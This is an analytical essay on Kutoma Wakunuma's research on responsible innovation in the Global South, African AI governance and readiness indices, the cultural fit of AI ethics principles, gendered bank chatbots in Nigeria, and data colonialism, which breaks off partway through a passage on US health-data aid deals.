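# Kutoma Wakunuma on data colonialism and AI governance for Africa

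## Wakunuma's work on technology ethics in the Global South up to 2022

Kutoma Wakunuma is a Zambian researcher who works in Britain on the ethics of digital technology, particularly in Africa. She is an associate professor at De Montfort University in Leicester and a member of its Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility. She and various co-authors have argued that the ethical principles applied to artificial intelligence (AI) come mostly from Europe and North America and may fit African societies badly. They also warn that foreign control of the data behind AI could amount to a new colonialism, and they want Africans to decide how AI is governed in Africa. She has co-written nearly all of this work, sometimes with another author listed first.

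Wakunuma studied development and gender before she worked on AI. De Montfort University's staff page, *Dr Kutoma Wakunuma*, lists a diploma in management information systems from Zambia, a master's degree in women's studies from Lancaster, and a doctorate from Coventry on information technology, development and gender. From 2009 she worked on several EU-funded research projects. ETICA dealt with the ethics of emerging information technologies, CONSIDER with the role of civil society groups in governing research, and SATORI with ways of assessing the ethical impact of research. From 2018 to 2021 she led De Montfort's share of RRING, a project on responsible innovation around the world. She had worked for about a decade in programmes that promoted European ideas of responsible technology before she began to criticise those ideas.

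The terms "Global North" and "Global South" recur in this work as shorthand for the richer, industrialised countries and the poorer, mostly formerly colonised ones. The labels are loose. Brazil, for example, fits neither well.

Responsible innovation means examining a technology's social and ethical effects during its development, together with the people it affects. The European Commission has been its main advocate, calling it "responsible research and innovation" and dividing it into six "keys": ethics, gender equality, governance, open access, public engagement and science education. Academics more often use four headings: anticipation (thinking ahead about consequences), inclusion (involving the people affected), reflexivity (questioning one's own assumptions) and responsiveness (changing course as a result).

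In their chapter of Eke, Wakunuma and Akintoye's *Responsible AI in Africa* (2023), Damian Eke, Schmidt Chintu and Wakunuma credit her 2022 conference paper with defining responsible AI as AI that is lawful, ethically defensible and acceptable to the society that uses it. Other definitions leave out social acceptability. In *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa*, Plantinga and colleagues (2024) report that international frameworks use the term for AI that puts fairness, accountability, transparency and social benefit first. A developer could try to meet that standard from anywhere, but finding out whether a society accepts a system requires asking its people.

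AI governance, finally, means the laws, policies, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI.

### Responsible innovation in the Netherlands, Brazil and Malawi

In the first of two relevant papers, *Reconceptualising responsible research and innovation from a Global South perspective* (2021), Wakunuma, de Castro and colleagues asked how the idea of responsible innovation would have to change to cover poorer countries as well as rich ones. The paper is not about AI. The other authors were Edurne Inigo, Vincent Blok, Vincent Bryce and Tilimbe Jiya, whose doctorate Wakunuma had supervised. The European Commission funded the work through the RRING project.

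They object that European definitions assume the innovator is a company or a university, the innovation is a new technology, and the state is strong enough to attach ethical conditions to its research money. A scholar who relies on these assumptions will find very little responsible innovation in rural Malawi, even though villagers, charities and small businesses there may well be working out together what a new practice should do and whom it should serve. The authors say such activities stay invisible because they "lack the vocabulary" of the European concept.

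To make the case, the team compared three countries chosen to be as different as possible. Income per head in their figures is about $300 in Malawi, $8,650 in Brazil and $45,600 in the Netherlands. Malawi has 258 research staff per million people and the Netherlands has 11,207. The team drew on policy documents, a UNESCO database of national research systems, and interviews with researchers, businesses, charities and officials. Because the interviewers did not expect anyone to know the term "responsible innovation", they asked how people tackled large social problems and involved others in the work, which is a sensible way to look for a practice that may exist without the name. In a second phase, the authors interpreted this material and pooled their own experience of the three countries.

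The evidence is thin, and the authors call the study exploratory. They report 16 interviews, but their country counts of eight for Brazil, four for the Netherlands and five for Malawi add up to 17. More important, the case descriptions make little visible use of the interviews and rely on published literature. The three countries were also picked for maximum contrast, so the study was bound to find one.

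The Dutch case shows the European model in its home setting. Research funders require applicants to set up panels of stakeholders, and a typical result is PEFerence, a consortium of companies, including Lego, that is developing plastics from plants. Even in the Netherlands, the authors concede, the principles have mostly reached academics who compete for public grants, and private firms have adopted them only to a limited extent.

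Malawi has little public research money and hardly any policy on the ethics of technology. The authors' main example is BASEflow, a company founded in 2017 that is helping to map every water point in the country, about a third of which consistently do not work. BASEflow also trains local people to manage supplies and hold providers to account, and it involves households in running services. The authors see this as responsible innovation from the bottom up. It is an odd choice for the leading example of such innovation in the Global South, though, because BASEflow is a digital company that works with the Malawian government on enforcing service standards and belongs to a programme that the Scottish Government funds.

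Brazil has both patterns. It has research agencies, ethics committees and large technology programmes similar to those in Europe. It also has public universities where researchers may spend part of their paid time on requests from local communities, and a cosmetics company, Natura, that designs and tests farming methods with the farmers who supply it. In the early 2000s, grassroots practice grew strong enough to shape national policy when the Brazilian government began buying food from local farmers for schools and hospitals.

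From these cases the authors drew two types of responsible innovation, with most real countries somewhere in between.

| | Capital-oriented | Livelihood-oriented |
|---|---|---|
| Main driver | Investment and markets | Subsistence and everyday needs |
| Where it happens | Large companies, universities | Communities, co-operatives, small and social enterprises |
| Knowledge | Formal science | A larger role for indigenous and informal knowledge |
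| How people take part | Formal consultation | Informal, local co-operation |
| Who pushes for it | Policy-makers and funders | Charities and civil society groups |

Community initiatives are the most important part of the livelihood column, and the cases document them best. The support for giving indigenous knowledge a prominent place is weaker. On Malawi, the authors write mainly about its potential, saying that it "could propel" research further although it is now neglected. They give no worked example of a Malawian innovation that depended on it. The paper discusses cultural values late and briefly. The authors argue that European responsible innovation rests on liberal individualism and so emphasises privacy, anonymity and autonomy, whereas societies in the Global South have strong community ties alongside steep inequality. This is the paper's most relevant claim for AI, but it has the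 least evidence behind it. It may be true, though neither the interviews nor the case studies test it.

The authors conclude that nobody should prescribe the normative content of responsible innovation for the Global South from outside, but this leaves open what makes a local practice responsible rather than merely local. A village committee can exclude women or tenants as effectively as a ministry can, and the authors themselves note that engagement in very unequal places may involve exploitation. Their working answer seems to be that an innovation is responsible when the people concerned help to make it. But Europeans call this inclusion, and it was already on the European list. The authors even say that the central principles of responsible innovation can be made out in Malawi. Their cases could be read as supporting a narrower finding that is easier to defend than the one they announce,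 namely that the principles applied quite well in the Global South but the institutions (the funding councils, ethics boards and stakeholder panels) did not.

Amoamo and Ruckstuhl (2024), in *Conceptualizing RRI from a Global South perspective through Indigenous innovation practices*, apply the criticism to Māori innovation in New Zealand's high-technology science. New Zealand is a rich country, so it belongs to the Global North by the 2021 paper's own economic definition. If the criticism also holds there, the distinction should depend on whose knowledge counts in the research system rather than on national income.

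### AI strategies and the UN development goals

In May 2022 Wakunuma took up AI governance directly in *Responsible AI, SDGs, and AI Governance in Africa*, a paper presented at IST-Africa, a conference on technology in Africa. Her co-authors were Ogoh, Damian Eke and Simi Akintoye, none of whom had co-written the earlier paper.

They start from national AI strategies, in which governments usually explain how they hope to use AI for economic development and often describe mechanisms meant to limit its harm. Canada published the first in 2017, and many countries followed. Many countries' development aims overlap with the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals on matters such as poverty, health and education that UN members adopted in 2015 and aim to reach by 2030. The authors reason that AI can help countries reach these goals but badly governed AI can get in the way, so a country without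 governance structures is worse placed to reach them.

To see which countries had such structures, they used two trackers. The AI Policy Observatory, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, is an online repository of national AI policies. The AI Readiness Index, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, scores governments on how prepared they are to use AI in public services. The researchers found that African countries were behind the rest of the Global South in building governance structures for AI on both trackers. This is more surprising than trailing Europe would be, because the rest of the Global South is also relatively poor.

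Few African frameworks existed. *AI Ethics Shopping and Governance and Shrinking in Africa* (Nkwo and Adamu, 2024) cites the 2022 paper for regulatory frameworks and policies in Mauritius, Egypt, Rwanda and South Africa, four of Africa's 54 countries. *AI in Africa* (Adams, 2022), written in the same month as the conference, lists Egypt, Rwanda and Mauritius as having published comprehensive strategies.

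In the 2022 edition of the Oxford index, published after the conference, Sub-Saharan Africa averaged 29.38 against a world average of 44.61, as the news site Condia reported.

The lag looks real on these measures, but its link to the development goals is less well supported. Eke, Chintu and Wakunuma later pointed to biased systems, threats to human rights and AI's energy use as reasons why AI might hold back some of the UN targets, and these are plausible. Showing that the lack of a strategy slows a country's progress on health or poverty, however, would require evidence that countries with strategies do better because of them. A tracker of policy documents could not provide that evidence, and in 2022 the oldest strategy in the world was five years old, so there had been little time for effects to show.

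The two papers also treat the absence of policy differently. In 2021 Wakunuma and her co-authors saw some advantage in Malawi's lack of policy, since community groups could fit their work to local needs without guidance from above that might not suit them. A year later, with other co-authors, she treated missing governance structures as a deficit with far-reaching consequences. The two positions are just about compatible. Wakunuma and her 2021 co-authors also wrote that good government support is "arguably beneficial", and a village needs a ministry's help to regulate a foreign AI company, though not to look after its water points. Neither paper makes this last argument, which the case for African AI governance needs.

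### What a readiness score can show

A readiness index is good at recording whether something exists. According to *The Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index (GARI)* (2025), a study of the Oxford index's data with Iraq as the test case, the government part of the index covers whether a country has an AI strategy, has adopted supporting laws, and can use AI to solve problems in public services. If nearly every government in a region lacks a strategy, a table of scores makes that hard to overlook.

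Readiness to use AI differs from governing it well, though. A state could become very capable of running AI in its police and welfare offices while giving citizens no way to challenge a decision. A published strategy may also go unused. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, a case study based on a workshop with officials from 12 countries, reports that African governments with strategies have trouble turning them into working governance. The problem is not limited to Africa. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the Global Center on AI Governance compared 135 countries in 2026 and found that laws and strategies were spreading faster than the institutions and enforcement tools to back them.

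Scores can also be too low. Diallo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* that gaps in the source data hide achievements, such as laws that encourage public and private bodies to work together on ethical AI, or incentives for investment in local technology firms. They want assessors to consider a country's income and stage of development, and perhaps how prepared its neighbours are. An index adjusted for income shows how well a government has used its resources, but a citizen facing a faulty AI system may care more about the unadjusted score.

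Nkwo and Adamu suggest that some African efforts at AI readiness may amount to mimicry, a possibility that is awkward for Wakunuma's argument. A government that copied a European strategy nearly word for word would probably score higher on any measure that rewards having a strategy, but it would have achieved rather little by the standards of the 2021 paper. The 2022 work assessed Africa's progress using measures from an organisation of mostly rich countries and a British consultancy, a year after Wakunuma had co-written a paper against judging the Global South by Northern checklists. Better data may not have been available, but a count of strategies cannot distinguish a framework that Africans developed themselves from one they borrowed.

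The same doubt applies to the content of the strategies. Most AI ethics guidelines consist of short, abstract principles such as fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. If European definitions of responsibility suit Africa poorly, these principles may too, since the 2021 paper had already called privacy and autonomy, among other values, products of liberal individualism. Principles as widely accepted as fairness might still be easier to apply there than a research funder's checklist.

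## The 2023 book's case that AI ethics leaves Africa out

*Responsible AI in Africa* examines whether those principles suit African societies. Wakunuma edited the book with Damian Eke and Simi Akintoye, and the European Union helped fund the work through the Human Brain Project. She co-wrote the introduction, a study of chatbots in Nigerian banks, and a chapter on the future of responsible AI in Africa. Others wrote the remaining chapters. One, by the philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem of the University of Pretoria, makes a more careful case than the introduction does.

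### From 84 guidelines to epistemic injustice

Eke, Wakunuma and Akintoye open their introduction with a 2019 review by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from around the world. Eleven principles recurred: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, privacy, beneficence (doing good), freedom and autonomy, trust, sustainability, dignity, and solidarity. The editors say that none of the 84 came from Africa or was written with African conditions in mind.

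The editors then argue that words such as "fairness" and "privacy" take their meaning from the culture in which people use them. They call this "safe to assume", and cite a 2019 review by Hagerty and Rubinov and a 2020 study by Robinson, who found that Nordic values had shaped how Nordic governments understood ideas like trust and openness. If that is right, principles from Europe, North America and East Asia may not suit Lagos or Lusaka, and people there may reject technology built on them. The editors therefore want African values to inform both AI systems and the rules for them. They also argue that leaving Africa's own moral traditions out of a "global" debate is epistemic injustice, which means wronging people by unfairly dismissing them as sources of knowledge.

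The claim that the principles do not fit Africa needs different evidence from the claim that Africa's exclusion is an injustice. Ignoring people who have something to say wrongs them even if the 11 principles suit them perfectly. But the count of guidelines cannot establish that anyone ignored African thinkers. Drafters elsewhere may have discounted them, or few African governments and companies may have had the money and staff to write guidelines (few had AI strategies even three years later). Only the first would clearly be an epistemic injustice. The editors say that the reasons for Africa's absence are not their focus, but the charge of injustice depends on those reasons.

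Ruttkamp-Bloem examines the reasons in more detail, using two ideas from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. In testimonial injustice, a prejudiced hearer gives a speaker too little credit. In hermeneutical injustice, a group lacks the concepts it needs to make sense of its own experience because others have kept it from having them. Ruttkamp-Bloem thinks shutting Africans out of AI debates probably helps produce biased systems, which then reinforce the prejudice that shut them out. She also points to practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of travelling from Africa to meetings in the North and the neglect of work already under way on the continent. She does not demonstrate the feedback loop, but she does describe how African views might come to be discounted, and others could test her account.

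### Do different readings mean that the principles fail?

Jobin and her colleagues also found that interpretations of the shared principles differed quite a lot between guidelines, which the editors cite in support of their argument. But the editors themselves say that all of those guidelines were non-African. If disagreement about the meaning of fairness showed that the principle had failed, it would have failed in Europe too. Fairness seems more likely to be a broad idea that everyone has to define in more detail.

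Later research has the same difficulty. For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 AI experts in 10 countries, including five experts from Kenya, Zambia, Ghana and Nigeria. The experts tended to treat privacy as something that families and communities share, transparency as a basis for trust rather than a technical disclosure, and fairness as a matter of access. One said that "you can't call it fair if people cannot even access it". The interviewers had asked them to define each value "based on your cultural context", so cultural differences in their answers are unsurprising. Many people in rich countries would also agree with the remark about access. The quotations supporting the collective view of privacy all come from one participant, listed under Bangladesh, who was talking about Māori families.

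Literal translation can also change a principle's meaning. Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange (2025) note in *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* that the Yoruba word used for trust, *gbekele*, means something closer to dependability, while the Tswana word *tshepa* means an expectation that others will behave responsibly. A company that advertised "trusted AI" in both languages would be making two different promises. This difference is a good reason to explain a principle carefully, but it hardly shows that the principle is wrong.

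A principle fails when people follow it faithfully and the result still wrongs those it was meant to protect. None of the three texts that Wakunuma co-wrote documents such a case. The closest example is a passage by Eke, Chintu and Wakunuma on facial recognition software that misidentifies Black people, and on a Ghanaian company's attempt to do better with more representative data. But misidentifying Black people violates fairness as Europeans and Americans already understand it, so the fault lies with the developers, who did not live up to the principle.

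There are better examples outside the book. A Ghanaian participant told Oguine and colleagues that technology companies apply their own rules about nudity in Ghana, although perceptions and even the law differ there. Individual consent is a more general example. Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) explains that data about one person can affect others, and that AI systems look for patterns across whole populations. A farmer who agrees to share her records may therefore expose neighbours who haven't agreed. The usual principle leaves them unprotected even if a company follows it fully. The same would be true in Leicester, however, so this is a reason to improve the principle everywhere.

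*Towards an Ethical AI Curriculum* (2026), a proposal for African schools, reports that scholars have proposed African ethics as both a "complement" and a "corrective" to Western AI ethics. The editors' evidence supports calling it a complement, but they would need more cases like consent to show that it is a corrective.

### Ubuntu, ujamaa and the roadmap

The book's remedy is in the chapter by Eke, Chintu and Wakunuma. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to act in accordance with human values, and the three writers ask whose values those should be. *Culture in the Code* (2026) argues more bluntly that the "human" values in this field are often Western. Eke, Chintu and Wakunuma observe that the discussion has relied on utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics, none of which, they say, has roots in Africa. That may be too sweeping, since the philosopher Mark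 Coeckelbergh suggests in the 2023 book's foreword that African ethics, with its attention to character, may have links with virtue ethics.

The book proposes African traditions in their place and names two, Ubuntu and Ujamaa. Ubuntu is a family of southern African ethical ideas that makes relations with others central to being a person, often rendered "I am because we are". Ujamaa is a Swahili term for familyhood or brotherhood, which the book uses for an ethic of communal solidarity. The book takes the values of interconnectedness, solidarity, communality and respect from such traditions. It spends little more than a phrase on each tradition, and it omits that Ujamaa was also the name of the socialist programme under which Julius Nyerere's government in Tanzania moved millions of rural people into planned villages in the 1970s, many of them by force. A designer who wants to build solidarity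 into software needs to know whether it means something neighbours offer one another or something a state demands.

The chapter then sets out a roadmap with three parts:

- **Frame the role of AI**, taking account of African needs, hopes and fears, and of who owns the data and algorithms.
- **Identify the values** to build in, drawing on ethical traditions and cultural practices.
- **Involve stakeholders** from different countries, languages, professions, genders and economic backgrounds.

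The authors don't work through an example, but their survey of African AI includes a company that can serve as one. Apollo Agriculture, in Kenya, uses satellite data and machine learning to advise farmers on credit. Suppose a lender wants to build something similar from scratch. It would have to decide what the system is for, such as reducing defaults or keeping farmers going through a drought, because a model that does well on one aim could do badly on the other. Farmers may fear losing their land or having the whole village learn what they owe. The lender would also need to settle who owns the data about their fields.

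The lender next applies the values. Acting on solidarity, it might let a savings group vouch for a member with a poor credit record. It could equally use solidarity to justify scoring farmers on how their relatives repay, which would be relational but would punish people for a cousin's bad harvest. The lender then consults the stakeholders, who disagree. A woman who farms land in her husband's name may want a loan that her in-laws cannot see, while the elders may think borrowing is a family decision.

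The roadmap usefully exposes these conflicts but has no method for settling them. It also lists stakeholders last, although the earlier parts depend on deciding whose hopes and values count. Under the roadmap, identifying values does require collaboration, so the lender would probably do best to start with them. Most of the questions would have come up anyway under the European headings of anticipation and inclusion. In this example, African ethics adds the savings group, an option that a designer who thought only about individual borrowers could easily miss.

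### Female chatbots in Nigerian banks

The chatbot study by Borokini, Wakunuma and Akintoye contains the most evidence of the three texts. The researchers checked the websites and social media accounts of the 22 commercial banks on the Nigerian central bank's list, as of December 2021. Ten had a chatbot or had once had one. They judged each bot's gender by its name, avatar and other descriptors such as pronouns, and counted seven as female, one as male and two as neutral.

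The 70% figure is slightly uncertain. The authors describe Ecobank's bot, Rafiki, as female in their discussion because of its avatar, but list it as neutral in their table. Counting it as neutral would lower the female share to 60%. Only three bots had clearly female names. However, the banks had already withdrawn the two bots that were neutral on every cue, so by the authors' count seven of the eight still in service were female.

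The researchers fear that the banks' female chatbots reinforce the expectation that women should be polite and always available. First City Monument Bank introduced its bot, Temi, as "your personal person", who would always have time for the customer. Sterling Bank promised that its bot, Kiki, would never ignore a message. The researchers connect this pattern with the shortage of women who build technology, citing a figure that women make up 18% of Nigeria's software developers. This is plausible, but they interviewed no developers or customers. The study therefore shows how the banks presented their bots, but not why they did so or what effect it had.

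The authors first recommend that banks consider whether they need a chatbot at all. Nigerian unemployment had reached 33.3% at the end of 2020, and they suggest that hiring and training more staff might be a better way to fix poor customer service. They advise banks that do want a bot to ask whether it needs a gender. Banks could also use gender to challenge a stereotype, for instance by giving a female bot a role that few women hold. The authors call for design guidelines on gender equality, more women throughout the banks, and government policies that make inclusion a priority.

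All this is hard to reconcile with the rest of Wakunuma's argument in the book. The banks had adapted their bots to local culture with some care, but the stereotypes remained. Temi is Yoruba for "my own", Access Bank's Tamada takes part of her name from the Igbo name for a first daughter, and the one male bot, Leo, sometimes wears a Yoruba cap. Companies often say that customers prefer female bots. If so, a bot like Temi could be lawful and socially acceptable, which are two of the three conditions in Wakunuma's definition of responsible AI, but fail the third, that it be ethically defensible. Much of the criticism of the bots also comes from a 2019 UNESCO report on female voice assistants. In this case, applying an international principle, gender equality, revealed a problem that local deployment had not prevented.

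Local control may still be worth having, but its value depends largely on which local people have it and what they are willing to question. The University of Cape Town's *African Feminist Interventions in AI Ethics* (2025) reports on a webinar in which Ololade Faniyi and Irene Mwendwa presented African feminism as a method of criticism rather than another viewpoint to include. By that standard, hiring more women for a bank's product team would achieve little if nobody there asked why the helper should be a woman.

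### Is there one African ethics?

The obvious objection to "African values" is that Africa has more than one culture. The editors concede that African societies "cannot be described as monolithic" but assert, without offering evidence, that Africans share common values, which communities describe in different ways. In the foreword, Coeckelbergh mentions an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 African languages and says that African ethics "is not one thing".

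The 2025 survey by Amugongo and colleagues provides mixed evidence. They questioned 157 people from 25 African countries who worked with AI or studied it. Respondents overwhelmingly agreed that people must always consider their families, neighbours and colleagues. They were divided on the more individualist statement that everyone has the right to live as they want without considering how their community might judge them. Majorities agreed with it in two countries of southern Africa, the home of Ubuntu (55% in Namibia and 53% in South Africa), while 83% of Zambian respondents disagreed.

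These percentages support only cautious conclusions. Some of the national groups may have had only five or six members, most respondents had links to two workshops on trust in AI, and 90% had degrees. The survey also had no comparison group from outside Africa, and many people elsewhere would presumably agree that nobody gets through life alone. Trust in AI also seems to depend on circumstances as well as upbringing. Of the 111 respondents living in Africa, 76 trusted AI in medical care, compared with 16 of the 46 who had grown up in Africa but now worked elsewhere.

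The objection weakens the book's remedy more than its complaint. If drafters of AI guidelines failed to consult Africans, the variety of African views makes that omission worse. But a developer following the roadmap's advice to build in African values has to know which values to include and whom to get them from.

### Can Ubuntu guide a design?

Even where people accept Ubuntu, it may be too vague to help much. Afrika Techno Policy describes a pattern in which authors list the problems of AI, introduce Ubuntu as an alternative, and praise care and solidarity without showing what would change. This description fits the chapter by Eke, Chintu and Wakunuma fairly well. Afrika Techno Policy excepts work on privacy, where some authors have used Ubuntu to argue for treating data as a shared resource under collective oversight. It also discusses a 2025 paper by Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who warn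 that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu can push women aside, a concern that could apply to the woman in the loan example.

Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) give the most detailed reply in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*. They themselves find earlier treatments of Ubuntu and trust in AI "somewhat superficial". They propose four principles: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity, and "design publicity", which means making public the reasons for a system's design so that people can judge whether its decisions are justified. They apply these principles at each stage of development, and one of their examples is a system that advises doctors on antibiotics.

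First, patients, doctors, pharmacists and developers would agree on a goal, such as fewer inappropriate prescriptions. Community representatives would help decide which personal data the system needs, and patients could refuse later uses of their data without penalty. The participants would then help design the system's explanations and choose the measures of success. These would include side effects such as "alert fatigue", when doctors see so many warnings that they stop reading them. After release, regular audits would check the advice, and the developers could return to an earlier version if an update made it worse.

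This scenario is specific enough to follow, so Ubuntu can be precise enough to guide design. But it does not describe a system that anyone has built, and much of it resembles ordinary participatory design. The authors accept that their principles may overlap with others. Their most distinctive proposal is collective consent, in which a community vets a system and each person also consents to it. That would solve the problem of the farmer and her neighbours, but it creates another when a community rejects a system that a particular patient wants, and the authors do not say who should prevail.

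### Universal principles and the UNESCO draft

Others may object that ethics varies less than the editors suppose. Coeckelbergh calls ethics "partly a universal matter", because people have similar needs, and gives human rights as an example. He also thinks Western ethics could learn from African ethics, for instance about respect for family and old age. The editors could accept all of this, because they ask for African contributions to common principles and their introduction does not require them to reject human rights.

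Ruttkamp-Bloem explains that a difference might remain because Western AI ethics tends to begin with individual rights, whereas much African political thought gives at least equal weight to duties. She relies mainly on the philosopher Kwame Gyekye, for whom the individual and the community have equal moral standing. On this view, people have rights, but they are born into relationships that also give them responsibilities towards others. She notes that African philosophers disagree about this. Claude Ake recognised only communal duties, and Motsamai Molefe puts duties ahead of rights. The distinction can matter in practice, because a rule based on individual rights often takes effect only when somebody complains, while a company with a duty to a community has to act even if nobody does.

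Even so, she wants to keep human rights protections and insists that cultural interpretation stay within international law. She compares typical Western lists of principles with those of Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, and finds considerable overlap. Sustainability appears in both, and Ubuntu is close to solidarity. Her main recommendation is to express principles in terms that each community recognises, so that people are more likely to follow them. This position is more modest than the editors' and easier to defend, but she too gives no evidence that familiar wording improves compliance.

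Her own career is the best counterexample to the claim that the global debate takes place without Africa. In 2020 she chaired the expert group that drafted UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which all 193 member states adopted in November 2021. The review of 84 guidelines dates from 2019, before the recommendation was drafted. The 2023 book came out after its adoption, but the editors do not discuss it in their introduction.

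Ruttkamp-Bloem's account of the drafting partly answers them. Her group's draft contained a value called "Living in harmony", which drew on Ubuntu as well as Buddhism and Taoism. After negotiations between governments, it became "Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". She calls this a solid compromise but regrets that a fair amount of the cultural content disappeared. So an African chair could get the idea into a global text but could not keep its wording. How much this matters depends on what the original wording added. Harmony requires more than peace and justice, since neighbours can live in peace, treat one another justly and still want nothing to do with each other.

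## Data colonialism: the argument, other critics and objections

Better principles would not change who holds the data that AI systems learn from. Eke, Chintu and Wakunuma discuss this subject in their chapter of the 2023 book, where they warn of data colonialism. The term, which they borrow from the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, refers to the claim that taking and controlling people's data for profit continues or resembles colonial extraction. The chapter's passage on datasets is only four sentences long.

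### From owning data to holding power

The passage follows a historical account in which slavery contributed to Europe's industrial growth, industry's need for raw materials drove colonial expansion, and colonial rule then hindered industrialisation in Africa. The authors fear that AI will widen the gap again. They reason that an AI system is only as good as its datasets and algorithms, so whoever controls those has power. If the Global North owns the datasets behind AI made for Africa, it holds that power over Africans, which others call data colonialism. Algorithms also carry the interests of their developers. The authors conclude that Africa needs AI built with African data and "culturally sensitive algorithms".

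The step about ownership has the least support. The chapter lists more than 30 AI systems in use in Africa and says that local experts developed many of them, but that big Northern technology companies influence, sponsor or control most. It doesn't trace who owns the data in each case. A Kenyan start-up might own its farmers' records and still rent all its computing from Amazon, which would be a different kind of dependence from not owning the data.

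The chapter also doesn't explain what would make an algorithm culturally sensitive. Most learning algorithms use the same mathematics in Nairobi as in California. The data, the goal that designers set and the way they measure success can differ, so the authors presumably mean these.

### The comparison with vaccine patents

The authors illustrate this kind of power with the COVID-19 vaccine. Citing a 2021 article in favour of a patent waiver, they say the vaccines' owners could have given up their intellectual property rights to help poorer countries get doses, but lacked the will. Those who hold data and algorithms would be in a similar position.

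The comparison between data and vaccines holds against the objection that people can copy data without using it up, which they cannot do with a dose of vaccine. If an American company copies a Ugandan hospital's records, the hospital still has them. But people can also copy a vaccine's formula without using it up. Patents made the formula scarce by law, and a company can make data scarce by keeping it secret.

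The comparison has other weaknesses. A patent can stop others from making a product even if they work out the recipe themselves. A foreign company that maps Kenya's farms doesn't stop a Kenyan company from mapping them too, although it may get there first and undercut its rival. The complaint during the pandemic was also that Africans could not get something others had made, whereas data colonialism concerns what others take from Africans.

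Africans whose data is copied may lose privacy, a say in how others use the data, and the money they could have charged for exclusive access. These are real losses, but Africans still have the data, whereas a country that loses land or copper no longer has it.

### What makes it colonial?

Couldry and Mejias (2018), in *Data colonialism*, make a bolder claim than the chapter that borrows from them. They think that turning human life into data for profit is a seizure of resources on a par with the land grabs that began European colonialism, as they explain in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2021). Those land grabs helped to create industrial capitalism, and the seizure of data may prepare the way for another stage of capitalism. It can affect people anywhere, including a commuter in Leicester whose phone reports her movements, although Couldry and Mejias expect the worst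 effects where the older colonialism had lasting effects.

Abeba Birhane, whom the chapter cites on algorithms, focuses more on what foreign technology does once it arrives. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, Birhane (2020) uses "algorithmic colonisation" to describe how foreign companies shape African life through AI that carries their interests and values. Birhane argues that corporations take the place of colonial governments, but grants that the line between the two is fuzzy. One example is Facebook's 2016 project to map the population of most of Africa, which in Birhane's view gave the company authority over what counts as knowledge about Africans.

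Birhane also argues that imported tools can fit badly and crowd out local ones. According to a source quoted in the paper, Nigeria imports 90% of its software. The best example of poor fit comes from medicine rather than AI. Mammograms work well in rich countries but do little to reduce breast cancer deaths in Sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, often arrive with advanced disease and have few treatments available. Physical examination works better for them. Birhane objects to a business model in which large technology companies impose their interests and stifle alternatives, not to Western AI as such.

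Eke, Chintu and Wakunuma see the problem as one of ownership and dependency. They worry that Africans who rely on Northern companies for know-how will not be able to understand or solve the problems that AI causes.

These views differ sharply on digital lending in Kenya. The chapter lists M-Shwari, a loan service on the telecom company Safaricom's network, as a way to reach customers who live far from a bank. Birhane sees the whole industry as profiting from the perpetual debt of the poor, and names Safaricom, whose shareholders included the British company Vodafone (40%) and the Kenyan government (35%). A larger Kenyan stake would ease the worry about ownership but would not help borrowers who cannot get out of debt.

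Couldry and Mejias would not accept African ownership as a cure either. On their theory, an African company that extracted data from its customers' lives for profit would be doing much the same thing as Google. The chapter cites them to support the view that Northern ownership is what makes the arrangement colonial, but they do not hold that view.

Mudeyi and Effoduh (2025), in *TWAILing AI Governance*, look to international law instead. They write in the tradition of Third World Approaches to International Law, whose scholars argue that the law helps to keep poor countries poor. They say that investment treaties protect foreign companies against new rules that would cut their profits, possibly including data protection laws, and that world trade rules on patents favour Northern companies. They want international law to recognise data sovereignty, by which they mean a country's control over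 its digital resources, like the control that newly independent states claimed over their minerals.

This would explain why a government might fail to act even if it wanted to. But Mudeyi and Effoduh name no treaty that has blocked a data law, and they themselves cite a Nigerian regulation that requires companies to keep certain data in the country.

### Developers in Nigeria and Ghana

*Towards Ethical and Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis at Lancaster University (Abraham, 2025), provides some evidence on dependency. It draws on interviews with 45 AI developers in Nigeria and Ghana and one focus group. Several described foreign control over their work. Clients sent data abroad for the serious modelling and left local developers to clean it or build the website. One said, "We are good enough to clean the data, not to analyse it." Others had no local datasets and relied on foreign ones, or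 complained that all their computing ran on Amazon's or Google's servers at prices they found high. One said that funders required frameworks that did not fit local problems such as land conflicts.

The interviews are useful as a description of how these developers see their position, but weaker as proof of colonialism. Abraham began with 15 experts, who recommended the other 30 from a developers' community linked to Google, and then interpreted the answers through postcolonial theory. The category "data/algorithm colonisation" included AI's environmental impact and the poor state of public universities. The study also had no comparison group, and a developer in Portugal might well make the same complaint about Amazon's prices.

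Local control of data may not bring trust. One developer said that clients preferred to give their data to non-Nigerians because they feared that a Nigerian might sell it. Abraham attributes this to colonial prejudice and may be right, but a law that kept the data in Nigeria would not reassure those clients.

### Health records in return for aid

The clearest recent demands for African data have come from the United States government. Since December 2025 it has been replacing its older health aid with bilateral agreements, and in many of them it asks for health data. Zimba (2026) reports in *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data* that around two dozen African countries have signed. The agreements are meant for programmes against diseases such as HIV and malaria rather than for AI, but medical AI is trained on patient records on this scale.

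Lerner and Barry-Jester (2026) report in *Digital Colonialism* that Uganda accepted a deal giving the United States direct access to nine Ugandan health data systems for seven years, including the one that manages individual patients' records. Uganda will receive $1.7 billion over five years, less than it used to get, and the amount will fall every year. The US government says the data will be aggregated and anonymised.

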